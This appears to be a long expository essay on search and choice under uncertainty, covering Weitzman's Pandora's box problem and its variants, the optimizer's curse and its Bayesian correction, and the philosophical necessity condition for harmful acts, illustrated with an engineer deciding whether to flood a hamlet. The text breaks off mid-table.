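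In an emergency, examining an option is often dangerous because it takes time. In a footnote, Weitzman allows for a chance that investigating a box causes a catastrophe that ends the search. Suppose that the engineer's assessment is free but takes time, and that the dam may fail in the meantime, with a loss of 100. If the chance of this is q, her expected loss is 7.6 × (1 − q) + 100q. This is less than 10 if q is below 2.4/92.4, or about 2.6 per cent. If she must also pay the fee of 1, the limit falls to about 1.5 per cent.

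Doing nothing has an expected loss of 40 and failure would mean a loss of 100, so the dam has a 40 per cent chance of failing. If that chance were spread evenly over twenty hours, each hour of delay would add two percentage points to the chance of failure before she acted. A free assessment would then be worth making if it took an hour and a quarter, but not if it took two hours. Somebody can therefore test the claim that there was no time to check, given estimates of how fast the danger was growing and how much a check might have saved.

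### A second unevaluated option

Suppose that the engineer could also divert the river into an abandoned quarry. The quarry is equally likely to hold, with no loss, or to leak, with a loss of 12. Finding out would cost 2. Suppose also that safety regulations forbid her to use any measure that nobody has assessed, so her position matches Pandora's.

The quarry's reservation value is 4, since 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2. An agent minimising losses starts with the lowest reservation value, so she should assess the quarry before the upstream release. She uses the quarry if it would hold, but if it would leak, she assesses the release and opens the spillway if the release is also unsuitable. Her expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8.6 = 6.3, compared with 6.5 if she assesses the release first.

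This order can be wrong if one of the options is about to disappear. Suppose the gates for the upstream release will be under water by the time she has assessed the quarry. Starting with the quarry then has an expected loss of 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while starting with the release still gives 6.5, so she should reverse the order. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines*, show that the damage from ignoring deadlines has no limit. In their example with two boxes, only the one with the slightly higher reservation value can wait. With one choice of numbers, someone who follows Weitzman's order gains about 0.01 on average but could have gained 1.

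Qin and colleagues also give a method that always achieves at least half of the best possible average. The agent chooses in advance which boxes to open and in what order, so that she reaches each one before its deadline, and sets a threshold for accepting a reward. She accepts or rejects each reward as soon as she opens the box. The best earlier guarantee was about a quarter. No method that decides on the spot can guarantee more than half, at least when compared with an agent who may go back to any box she has opened.

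### Taking an option without examining it

Weitzman's Pandora cannot keep a box she hasn't opened. This rule suits his example of research, since a firm cannot use a process it hasn't developed, but many other options can be chosen without being examined first. The student can accept a place at a school he has never visited. If safety regulations didn't prevent it, the engineer could divert the river without first studying the likely effects.

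If the quarry is her only unevaluated option, she should divert the river into it without assessing it first. That has an expected loss of 6. Assessing the quarry first and falling back on the spillway if it would leak has an expected loss of 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. A bad report would save her only 2, the difference between a leak and the spillway, and she would get one only half the time, so the assessment would save her 1 on average but add 2 to her loss.

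*Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) gives the general result for one unevaluated option and a fallback. The agent can take the fallback, assess the option, or take the option unseen, and the best choice depends on how bad the fallback is. The boundary between assessing the option and taking it unseen is its "backup" value b, at which E[max(X − b, 0)] = c. The boundaries for the engineer's two options are as follows.

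| Unevaluated option | Take the fallback if its loss is | Assess the option if the fallback loss is | Take the option unseen if the fallback loss is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream release | below 5.3 | between 5.3 and 28.6 | above 28.6 |
| Quarry | below 4 | between 4 and 8 | above 8 |

If the spillway were jammed and the quarry didn't exist, for example, the engineer's fallback would be doing nothing, with a loss of 40. She should then release the water upstream without assessing that option first. Even its bad outcome, a loss of 30, is better than doing nothing, so no report could change her decision.

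An option is therefore worth examining when the agent doesn't know whether she would choose it. If she is sure that it is better or worse than the fallback, she would spend resources on information she won't use. If people ask why she didn't check, she can justify her decision by showing, with figures, that nothing she might have learned would have changed what she did. "It looked worse than what I did" is a much weaker justification, as the upstream release shows.

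With both unevaluated options and a working spillway, the engineer's best plan is one that neither calculation suggests by itself:

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Open the spillway | 10 |
| Assess the quarry, then the release if the quarry would leak | 6.3 |
| Divert the river into the quarry unassessed | 6 |
| Assess the release, then divert into the quarry unassessed if the release is bad | 5.8 |

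When every measure needed an assessment, she did best to start with the quarry. Now she does best to start with the release and never assess the quarry. The quarry's average loss of 6 makes it a good fallback even without an assessment, which would use 2 units for little benefit.

Doval found this reversal in her example of three schools. If the student has offers only from A and B and must visit a school before enrolling, he should start with A. If he can enrol without visiting, he should start with B. If he then finds that B is worth 0, he can accept A unseen, because he knows it is worth at least 1, and save the cost of a visit. His average result is 2.625 if he starts with B and 2.5625 if he starts with A.

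Doval says that when he has all three offers, he should visit C first and let what he finds there determine whether he goes to A or B next. Her figures don't quite show this. If C is worth 0, starting with B is better, and if C is worth 1.5, both orders give 2.625, so he could start with B every time. But if we raise the 1.5 to 1.8, starting with A gives 2.6625, while starting with B still gives 2.625. So her conclusion is right, and no order fixed in advance can be the best one.

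Weitzman's rules work because the agent can do only one thing with a closed box, which is open it. Scully and Terenin explain that if opening a box is the right next step when the alternative is worth 10, it is still the right step when the alternative is worth 5. This is no longer true once the agent can also take the box unseen. With a fallback loss of 6, the engineer should assess the quarry, but with a fallback loss of 10, she should use it without assessing it. Her fallback depends on what she has learned about her other options, so she can't decide what to do with the quarry from a single number assigned to it.

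### How hard the problem becomes

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard when the agent may choose an option without examining it. A fast method for solving every case would therefore also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts from one of these problems, which is to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Fu and colleagues turn each number into an option and add two more, so that the best order for examining the options shows how to divide the list. Each option has only three possible rewards, so the problem is hard even when the individual options are simple.

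Fu and colleagues showed that the best plan nevertheless has a simple form, as did Beyhaghi and Cai (2022) independently in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. The agent sets aside one option that she is willing to take unseen and begins examining the others in a fixed order. If she finds something good enough, she rules out taking anything unseen and follows Weitzman's rules for the remaining options. If she doesn't, she takes the option she set aside. The engineer's plan has this form, with the quarry set aside and the release examined first. The hard part is choosing which option to set aside and in what order to examine the others.

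An agent who will accept slightly less than the best average reward has several methods available. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg point out that the better of two very crude methods guarantees at least half of the best average reward. The first is to follow Weitzman's rules and never take an option without examining it. The second is to take the option with the highest average without examining any. The best plan gets part of its average reward from options it examines and the rest from options it takes unexamined. The first method earns at least as much as the examined part, and the second earns at least as much as the unexamined part, so the better of the two earns at least half of the total.

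Beyhaghi and Kleinberg also studied agents who decide at the start which options they will never examine and which they will never take without examining. Since an agent takes only one option, there is no point in putting more than one in the "never examine" group. With n options, that leaves n + 1 plans to compare. They proved that the best of these achieves at least 63 per cent of the optimum. Guha, Munagala and Sarkar had already proved a bound of 80 per cent in 2008, in work on wireless networks that other researchers overlooked for years. Their proof covered rewards with finitely many possible values. Beyhaghi and Cai extended it to all distributions, and in some cases no plan of this kind achieves more than 80 per cent. The engineer has three such plans, and the best one, never assessing the quarry, is also the best plan of any kind.

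Both 2022 papers contain an approximation scheme that finds a plan within any chosen margin of the optimum, such as 1 per cent. The computing time grows manageably with the number of options but rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

These percentages apply to gains. For losses, Scully and Doval give a method whose expected loss is never more than a third above the minimum. The agent tosses a weighted coin for each option to decide whether she must examine it before taking it, and then follows Weitzman's rules. The weight depends only on that option's own figures. The coin should come up "examine" 60 per cent of the time for the quarry and more than 98 per cent of the time for the upstream release. The engineer's expected loss is then about 6.1, or 5 per cent more than the minimum of 5.8.

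The hardness result therefore matters less in practice than it might seem. An agency with twenty unevaluated options could work out by hand a nearly perfect order in which to study them, provided it had the relevant probabilities and costs. Lacking those figures would be a better excuse for a poor order than the difficulty of finding the perfect one.

### Cheap looks, unknown odds and the price of an assessment

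Assessments can usually be done in stages. An engineer can telephone someone who knows the river before she commissions a full study. In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) let Pandora partly open a box for a lower fee and then decide whether to open it fully. Suppose a telephone call would expose half of the cases in which the upstream release is bad. The call then has a 0.35 chance of showing that the release is bad and saving the engineer the full study's fee of 1, so it is worth making if it costs less than 0.35. At a cost of 0.2, it lowers her expected loss from 8.6 to 8.45.

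Finding the best mixture of partial and full openings is again NP-hard when there are many boxes. Aouad and colleagues found that exact calculation was impractical with only about ten boxes, but they derived thresholds, similar to Weitzman's, for when to open a box partly, open it fully or stop. In their simulations, these thresholds determined what to do in more than 92 per cent of situations on average.

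Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, consider an agent deciding whether to open boxes when she has no idea how likely each reward is. One cautious rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. Under this rule she would never open a box, because in the worst case they are all empty.

Auster and Che instead have the engineer minimise her greatest possible regret, the difference between what she gets and what she would have got had she known what was in the boxes. Suppose she knows that the upstream release will lose either 2 or 30 units but has no probability for either. If she doesn't assess it and it was the better option, she regrets 7 units, the saving of 8 less the fee. If she assesses it and it was the worse option, she regrets the fee of 1. She minimises the larger of her two expected regrets by assessing the release with a probability of seven in eight.

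With more boxes, she also risks looking in the wrong ones. Auster and Che prove that her worst case is always either no reward or a single reward in the box she is least likely to open. As a result, adding options can make her less willing to start searching. Suppose the engineer has sixteen unassessed measures, each of which costs 1 to assess and would either save her 8 or be useless. Even if she were certain that exactly one of them worked, finding it would take 8.5 assessments on average, which would cost more than the 8 it would save. The regret-minimising choice is to assess none of them and open the spillway.

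Auster and Che use this to explain why shoppers who face a very large selection often buy nothing. It is less attractive as a guide to choices that harm other people, since an agent could defend herself by pointing out how many alternatives she had failed to examine. Her defence also depends on having no information about where to look. If experience suggested that three in ten such measures work, independently of one another, she would expect to find a good one after three or four assessments and should start immediately. Auster and Che note that a recommendation about where to begin makes searching worthwhile again.

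Sometimes a seller, such as a house inspector, sets the fee for each assessment. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (Chawla, Christou and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a seller can earn as much as possible from a buyer who follows Weitzman's rules. It shows that fees that make all the reservation values equal always earn the seller at least a quarter of the maximum, while charging the same fee for every assessment can earn him far less.

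In one of their examples with two houses, the fees that are best for the seller leave the buyer exactly as well off as if she had never started. Similarly, if only one consultant could assess the upstream release, he could charge the engineer 2.4, and her expected loss would be 10 whether or not she hired him. A high fee for examining alternatives is therefore weak evidence that they weren't worth examining, if the person who set the fee could have lowered it.

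### What the model assumes

Weitzman listed many features of real searches that he had left out, and warned that his rules depend on these simplifications more than one might suppose. One of the most important is that the options are independent. Suppose the engineer has two upstream gates instead of one, each with the same figures as before. If the gates are independent, she should assess one and, if it is bad, assess the other, for an expected loss of 7.62. But if both gates empty into the same channel, a bad report on one may mean that the other is bad too. The second assessment would then add no information, and an engineer who followed the rules anyway would have an expected loss of 9.3. The reservation values are the same in both cases because she calculates each gate's value separately.

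The problem can become impractical to solve when an agent doesn't know how the options are related and can only learn this from past examples. In their survey, Beyhaghi and Cai describe a 2020 result by Chawla and colleagues showing that the number of examples she needs to get anywhere near the smallest possible loss grows exponentially with the number of options.

The model assumes that the probabilities are known. This is less of a problem than it appears, at least for a single option, because a rough estimate like the engineer's is often enough. If nobody has tried anything similar, though, it is harder to see where even a rough estimate would come from. The model also assumes that every assessment is accurate, and errors matter more when the agent picks the best-looking of many options.

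The assumption of a known list is harder to relax. Pandora can see all her boxes from the start, so she knows about every option, including those she hasn't evaluated. An agent might treat "spend an hour trying to think of something else" as one more box, with a fee and a range of possible rewards. It would then have to estimate the value of ideas it hasn't had, based only on how often such hours had been useful in the past. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) points out that Pandora can also open every box from the beginning. In practice, an agent may have to do something first to make an option available, as when the engineer must clear a road before anyone can reach the upstream gates.

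Lastly, the model adds the fee for the assessment and the loss of the hamlet into the same sum. If the fee were 3, assessing the release would give an expected loss of 10.6, and the engineer should open the spillway without assessing it. She could give destroyed homes more weight than money by doubling every loss except the fee, which would raise the most she should pay for the assessment from 2.4 to 4.8. But some fee would still be too high, and above it she would flood the hamlet without checking whether she had to. The residents would lose a 0.3 chance of keeping their homes so that somebody else could save the fee, and Weitzman's sum does not take into account who pays the fee or who loses their home.

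## Why the best-looking of many options disappoints

Real assessments, unlike Pandora's, contain errors. An option can look best because it is good or because the assessor overrated it, and the more options there are, the more likely it is that the assessor has greatly overrated at least one.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an analyst who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than that estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased (its errors average out to zero). They define an option's true value as the one she would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. In practice, she might have $50,000 for a study when finding the true value would cost millions.

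### Three options worth nothing

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are each worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent who picks it expects 0.85 and gets 0. The average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty.

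The proof is short. Call the option with the highest estimate k and the option that is truly best m, and write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. The last term is the error in the estimate of m, which averages zero because that estimate is unbiased. The first term is the agent's disappointment, so its average cannot be below zero. The average is above zero whenever she has some chance of picking the wrong option.

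Average disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values differ, but their simulation contained an error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures for average disappointment. All the numbers below except the percentages are in standard deviations of the estimates.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
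|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The curse therefore shrinks much more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. Even an agent who picks the best option almost three-quarters of the time should expect to lose about half a standard deviation.

### A hundred plans that each do harm

When the estimates are of harm, the agent picks the option with the lowest estimate, and that estimate tends to be too low. Suppose the engineer can combine the settings of several gates into 100 different release plans. Each would do harm of 10, the same as flooding the hamlet. She doesn't know this, and her estimate for each plan has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4.

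The highest and lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve are 5.015 standard deviations apart on average (Cook 2026, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*). The lowest is therefore about 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, and the engineer's lowest estimate averages 10 − 2.51 × 4, or about 0. She will think that plan is harmless, choose it over the spillway and do just as much damage.

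A safety limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she may use any plan with an estimated harm below 2, a type of screening that some planning algorithms use. A plan passes only if its estimate is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. But the chance that all 100 plans are rejected is about 0.977¹⁰⁰, or 10 per cent, so there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one passes. Someone who tested the limit on one plan at a time would think it quite reliable. To reduce the chance that any of the 100 passes to 2.3 per cent, she would have to lower the limit to about −4, and then only plans that looked clearly beneficial could pass.

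An agent who accepts an option because its estimate passes a threshold will overvalue it on average, even if she never compares it with another. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) names this version of the problem and argues that it is the most general one. Economists had already described the "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

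California's highway contracts give some idea of how large the effect is in practice. The state asks contractors for bids and usually hires the lowest bidder. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 of these projects from 2000 to 2014. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion. They used the 131 projects with only one bidder to estimate how much bids underestimate costs in general, since the state had no other bids to choose from. They attributed about 24 per cent of the overrun to this general tendency and 67 per cent to the selection of low bids. Their model left 9 per cent unexplained.

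The split is rough, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for selection's share runs from 49 to 82 per cent and contractors may bid differently when they face no competition. But it suggests that penalising over-optimistic forecasters, a common proposal, would remove only a small part of the overrun. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also show why people tend to blame the forecasters. Someone who looks only at the chosen projects sees costs mostly above the estimates and cannot tell that the rejected estimates were less optimistic.

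### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence and combining it with a prior, which is what the agent would expect of such an option before assessing it. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the calculation is simple:

corrected estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

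The true variance is the squared standard deviation of the options' true values, and the error variance is the squared standard deviation of the errors. In the example above, all the plans do the same harm, so w is 0 and every corrected estimate is 10.

Now suppose the plans really differ, with true harms that average 10 and have a standard deviation of 3. The errors still have a standard deviation of 4, so w is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36. The estimates vary more than before, with a standard deviation of 5, and the lowest of 100 estimates is about −2.5 on average. The corrected figure is 10 + 0.36 × (−12.5) = 5.5, which is the harm the chosen plan will do on average.

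About five or six of these plans would pass the safety limit of 2. Their true harm averages 6.4, and only about one in 25 of them really does less than 2.

In Muehlhauser (2011), *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader objects that the correction only produces new estimates, so the agent faces the same problem when she picks the best of those. The correction avoids this problem if the prior is right, though most adjustments would not. With the right prior, plans with a corrected estimate of 5.5 do 5.5 on average. The agent chooses by looking at the assessments, which the corrected estimates already take into account, so she learns nothing more about a plan from having chosen it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the proof and adds that choosing by corrected estimates does at least as well, on average, as choosing by raw ones.

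### Whether the curse leads to worse choices

In a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance determines your situation, and you then choose between two options whose payoffs you can only estimate. He argues that the curse lies in using the estimates for the chosen options to work out what the whole tree is worth, and that picking the better-looking option in each situation is still sensible.

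Suppose a flood agency must choose between two measures on 50 occasions, the two always do equal harm, and the errors in its estimates of harm have a standard deviation of 4. If the agency always picks the measure with the lower estimate, that estimate will be about 2.3 too low on average. The choices themselves do no damage, since the measures are equally harmful, but the agency will underestimate the total harm by about 113. If it relies on that total to decide against building a second reservoir, it may make a serious mistake.

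Gelman published a paper on such trees with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler's paper and independently of it. He says his paper has been cited only three times and that Smith and Winkler made a much better case for the problem's importance. Their paper is about one choice among many options with different amounts of uncertainty, while Gelman's is about many choices between two options.

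Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, reach a similar conclusion about business experiments. They separate the error in the winner's estimate from the regret of not having picked the best option. No correction they simulated was best for every purpose, but ranking the options by their raw averages gave the lowest regret. Some corrections also make estimates less precise, so a manager may be unable to tell whether the winner beats what the company already does.

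The same is true of the engineer's 100 plans. Her errors are equally large for every plan, so correcting her estimates doesn't change their order or which plan she picks. That plan does 5.5 on average, while the best of the 100 does about 2.5. The correction doesn't reduce this difference of 3, but more accurate assessments would. If she halved the standard deviation of her errors, the plan she picked would do about 3.7.

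An important exception to Gelman's point is the comparison with a fallback. Opening the spillway does harm of 10, so a plan that does 5.5 is still an improvement. But if the spillway did only 4, an engineer who trusted the raw estimate of −2.5 would give up a safe fallback for a worse plan.

### Why poorly examined options win too often

The curse also leads to worse choices when some estimates are less accurate than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator ranking 30 programmes by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors had a standard deviation of 50 for 15 "grounded" programmes and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. A speculative programme ranked first in 93 per cent of ten thousand runs. Funding the top grounded programme would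 have saved nearly twice as many lives as funding whichever programme ranked first overall.

The same thing happens with harm. Suppose the engineer has ten well-studied plans and ten poorly studied ones, and in both groups the true harm averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3.

| | Well-studied plans | Poorly studied plans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 1 | 4 |
| Average of the lowest estimate | 5.1 | 2.3 |
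| Weight w | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Average true harm of the plan with that estimate | 5.6 | 7.2 |

The best-looking poorly studied plan does more harm than its rival, although it appears to do less than half as much. Uncertainty can raise an option's reservation value when it reflects a wide range of possible outcomes, but not when it reflects a wide range of errors in the estimate.

Removing bias from the estimates can make the choice worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö describe ten options with fairly accurate estimates that are 2 too high on average, and ten with very inaccurate estimates that are only 0.1 too high. The best option is probably in the accurate group, but one from the other group is likely to have the highest estimate. If the agent subtracts each group's average error from its estimates, the accurate group's estimates drop more, and she does worse by about 0.4 on average.

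When the agent doesn't know which estimates are unreliable, an extreme estimate may itself be a sign of unreliability. Denrell and Liu (2012) argue this about people's performance in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Suppose that the errors in the engineer's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for half the plans and 12 for the other half, and that nobody recorded which plans are which. Plans with an estimated harm of 5 actually cause an average harm of about 7.4. Plans with an estimated harm of 0 cause more, about 9.1 on average, because almost all of them come from the half with the larger errors.

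titotal's Bayesian correction multiplied the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. A grounded programme then ranked first 90 per cent of the time, and the choice between the two groups was right in about 75 per cent of runs, up from about 30 per cent without the correction. The corrected ranking also saved more lives than ignoring the speculative programmes. So ignoring poorly examined options is better than taking their estimates at face value, but it misses some good ones.

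The charity evaluator GiveWell does something of each kind. According to titotal, it multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. It also has a fund limited to programmes backed by many randomised trials. But it doesn't correct for picking the top programmes from a ranking, and says that its close scrutiny already reduces this problem.

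### Where the prior comes from

The engineer's correction depends on knowing that such plans do harm of 10 on average. If she believed the average was 5, she would correct the estimate of −2.5 to 2.3, but the plan would really do harm of 5.5. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people usually know less about the options than an ideal prior would require, so they assume too wide a range of true values and correct too little.

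One solution is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the 100 estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and the errors have one of 4, the variance of the true values must be about 25 − 16 = 9. But this requires her to know how large her errors are. If their standard deviation were 3, she would correct the same estimate of −2.5 to 2.0, and if it were 4.5, to 7.6. She could hardly distinguish these cases without checking some past estimates against what happened.

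Estimating the prior this way can also go wrong if the accuracy of an estimate is related to the option's true value. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found this in estimates of how well children from poor families do in different American neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods with few poor families tend to be better places for poor children to grow up, but their estimates are less accurate because there are fewer children to study. The usual correction pulls these estimates furthest towards the overall average, so it underrates many of the best neighbourhoods. For a few measures of success, choosing by the corrected estimates led to worse neighbourhoods than choosing by the raw ones. Chen gets better results by pulling each estimate towards the average for neighbourhoods with similarly accurate estimates.

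The same problem could arise with harmful plans. The usual correction will overstate the harm of plans that engineers neglect because everybody assumes they are safe, and understate the harm of plans they neglect because testing them is dangerous. An agent should therefore ask why people neglected an option before correcting the estimate for it.

Ben-Haim doubts that the necessary probabilities are available and suggests a method that doesn't use them. The agent sets a limit on acceptable harm and chooses the plan whose estimate could be most wrong, relative to its typical error, without the harm exceeding that limit. With a limit of 10, the well-studied plan in the table could be wrong by 4.9 times its typical error and the poorly studied one by only 1.9 times, so the engineer should choose the well-studied plan. But with a limit of 5, the well-studied plan's estimate of 5.1 is already above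 the limit, while the poorly studied plan's estimate is below it. A strict limit can therefore lead an agent to choose the options she knows least about.

### Errors that many options share

The engineer probably estimated all 100 plans with the same model of the river, so if the model is wrong, many of her estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Smith and Winkler show with an example that shared errors weaken the curse. Suppose two plans each do harm of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 6 or 14. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is 6, and the lower estimate averages 8. If the plans share the same error, that chance is only 50 per cent, and the lower estimate averages 10, the true harm.

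If the estimates for all 100 plans were off by the same amount, the plans would still be in the right order. In the version where the plans' true harms differ, the lowest estimate would average 2.5, which is also the best plan's average true harm. An engineer who assumed the errors were independent would correct that estimate to 7.3 and might reject an excellent plan.

Shared errors are more dangerous in another way, because they are harder to detect. If every plan really did harm of 10, the chance that at least one would appear to meet the safety limit of 2 would be 90 per cent with independent errors and only 2.3 per cent with a shared error. But if a shared error made one plan appear safe, it would make all 100 appear safe, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal the mistake. The engineer could notice it only by comparing the plans with something she had estimated differently,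 such as the spillway.

A second, independent estimate helps with both problems and doesn't require a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if you choose an option using one set of estimates and predict its value from another, the prediction is unbiased. But you then choose using only part of the information. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, a method of this kind removed bias best when the options were similar.

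If the engineer's errors are independent, only the plans that pass the safety limit would need a second assessment, about two out of 100 on average. The chance of accepting at least one plan that does harm of 10 would fall from 90 per cent to about 5 per cent if those plans had to pass again. But the second assessors would have to use a different model of the river, or they would repeat any error in the first one.

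## When a harmful act counts as necessary

So far the engineer has been asking which option would do the least harm. But the people in the hamlet want to know whether she had to flood their homes at all. Philosophers have mostly studied this question in cases of self-defence, where killing an attacker is wrong if you could have stopped her by tripping her.

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, lists four conditions that most philosophers place on justified self-defence. The defender must face an unjustified threat, and there must be some ground for preferring his interests to those of the person he harms. The harm must also be proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it. Philosophers had written a great deal about the other three, but Lazar thought they had neglected necessity and that the usual understanding of it was inadequate.

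### From the simple definition to a trade-off

A harm is usually considered necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by harming the attacker less. If he can save his life either by killing her or by breaking her leg, he must break her leg.

This leaves out harm to anyone else. Suppose the defender can shoot the attacker in the arm or the leg, which would hurt her equally, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. He should aim at the arm. Proportionality doesn't fully explain why. If he is also saving nine other people, hitting the bystander might well be proportionate, but it would still be pointless. He also can't simply add up everyone's injuries, since he shouldn't hurt a bystander to spare his attacker a slightly worse wound. Lazar therefore counts "morally weighted" harm, in which an injury to a bystander counts for more than the same injury to the attacker.

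In three of Lazar's cases, the verdict on necessity depends on whether we judge by all the facts or by the defender's evidence.

| What the defender does | Judged by the facts | Judged by his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots the attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Shoots her in the leg and hits an artery, so that she dies. By a fluke, a shot to the head would have left her alive | Unnecessary | Necessary |
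| Throws a grenade instead of shooting her, with a bystander next to her. By luck, both survive | Necessary | Unnecessary |

Lazar judges necessity by the defender's evidence. A defender who can shoot an attacker dead could almost always disable her instead by hitting exactly the right spot at the right angle. If the existence of such a shot made killing unnecessary, lethal self-defence would almost never be permissible, which he calls a "very short route to pacifism". He considers comparing options by their risk of harm, without mentioning evidence. This works for the leg and the grenade, but not for the button, because pressing it is less risky than shooting whether or not the defender knows about it. He therefore combines risk and evidence, so that a harm is necessary if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence could not avert the threat by risking less morally weighted harm.

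The largest change comes from options that may fail. Suppose the defender can shoot the attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or try to disarm her, which would only break her rib but has a 0.5 chance of working. Disarming her could avert the threat, so the definition requires it, and would require it even if the chance were 0.1. Lazar then tries a definition that lets the defender seek the best chance of success that is proportionate and choose the least harmful way of getting it. This allows him to shoot, but it would also allow him to kill her rather than break her rib if disarming her had a 0.85 chance of working, when shooting would improve his chances by only 0.05. Requiring him to accept a "similar" chance of success creates the same problem at the point where two chances stop counting as similar.

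Lazar concludes that no threshold will work and that the defender has to weigh the risk of causing harm against the risk to the people under threat. On his final definition, a harm is necessary if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful alternative, its extra risk of morally weighted harm is justified by a reduction in the risk to the people under threat.

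He illustrates this with pairs of numbers, the harm an option inflicts followed by the harm it averts. Choosing (11, 10) over (10, 10) inflicts one more unit and averts nothing more, so (11, 10) is unnecessary. Choosing (15, 14) over (10, 10) inflicts five more units and averts only four more. One unit is superfluous, so (15, 14) is also unnecessary, even though it protects the victims better. In general, an option that inflicts I₁ and averts A₁ passes against a less harmful one that inflicts I₂ and averts A₂ if

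I₁ − I₂ ≤ A₁ − A₂

Lazar doesn't say how much the defender's life counts relative to the attacker's. Suppose that his life counts for 100, her death for 20 because she is to blame, and her broken rib for 1. Shooting her then inflicts 19 more harm than disarming her. If shooting has a 0.9 chance of working and disarming has a 0.5 chance, shooting averts 40 more harm, which outweighs the extra 19, so it is necessary. If disarming has a 0.85 chance, shooting averts only 5 more and is unnecessary. The boundary is at 0.71. At 0.5, disarming her also counts as necessary, because the only option that harms her less is to do nothing. A defender who is reluctant to kill may therefore still choose to disarm her.

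McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, reached a similar view independently. His *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (2016) gives two examples involving soldiers who want to save 100 civilians. In the first, one method is certain to save the civilians but also kills a bystander, while another kills no bystander but has an 80 per cent chance of success. The certain method saves 20 more civilians on average, and McMahan thinks the bystander's death is necessary. In the second, one method kills ten enemy soldiers and has a 99 per cent chance of saving the civilians, while another is certain to save them but kills two bystanders and no enemy soldiers. Here the certain method saves one more civilian on average but kills two innocent people, so McMahan thinks the soldiers should accept the slightly lower chance.

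### What an unassessed alternative cannot supply

The people in the hamlet threaten nobody, so the engineer has no reason to discount their interests. She needs a lesser-evil justification. As McMahan defines it, this allows someone to harm an innocent person when that is necessary to prevent substantially greater harm to other innocent people. Lazar thinks his necessity condition probably applies to these justifications too.

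The engineer therefore has to compare flooding the hamlet with doing nothing and with other ways of saving the town. She has made the first comparison and found that flooding the hamlet does harm of 10 and averts harm of 40. She hasn't made the second, because nobody has assessed the upstream release. She can therefore say that flooding the hamlet is a lesser evil than letting the dam fail, but not yet that it is the least evil thing she could do.

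A harmful choice isn't justified just because the alternatives might have been even worse, though people often defend one this way. Almost any option that nobody has assessed might have turned out better or worse. If the chance of a worse result were a justification, everyone who made a harmful choice would have one. Foot's judge could use it to rule out every other way of calming the rioters, and the police could use it to rule out every alternative to torture.

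The engineer has a rough estimate, which is better than this and gives her good reason not to release the water upstream without assessing the release. But she can also assess it first, at a cost of 1. The table puts her options in Lazar's terms, assuming that every measure fully protects the town. It subtracts the cost of the assessment from the harm averted, as Lazar does with incidental harms to a defender.

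| What the engineer can do | Harm inflicted | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Open the spillway immediately | 10 | 40 |
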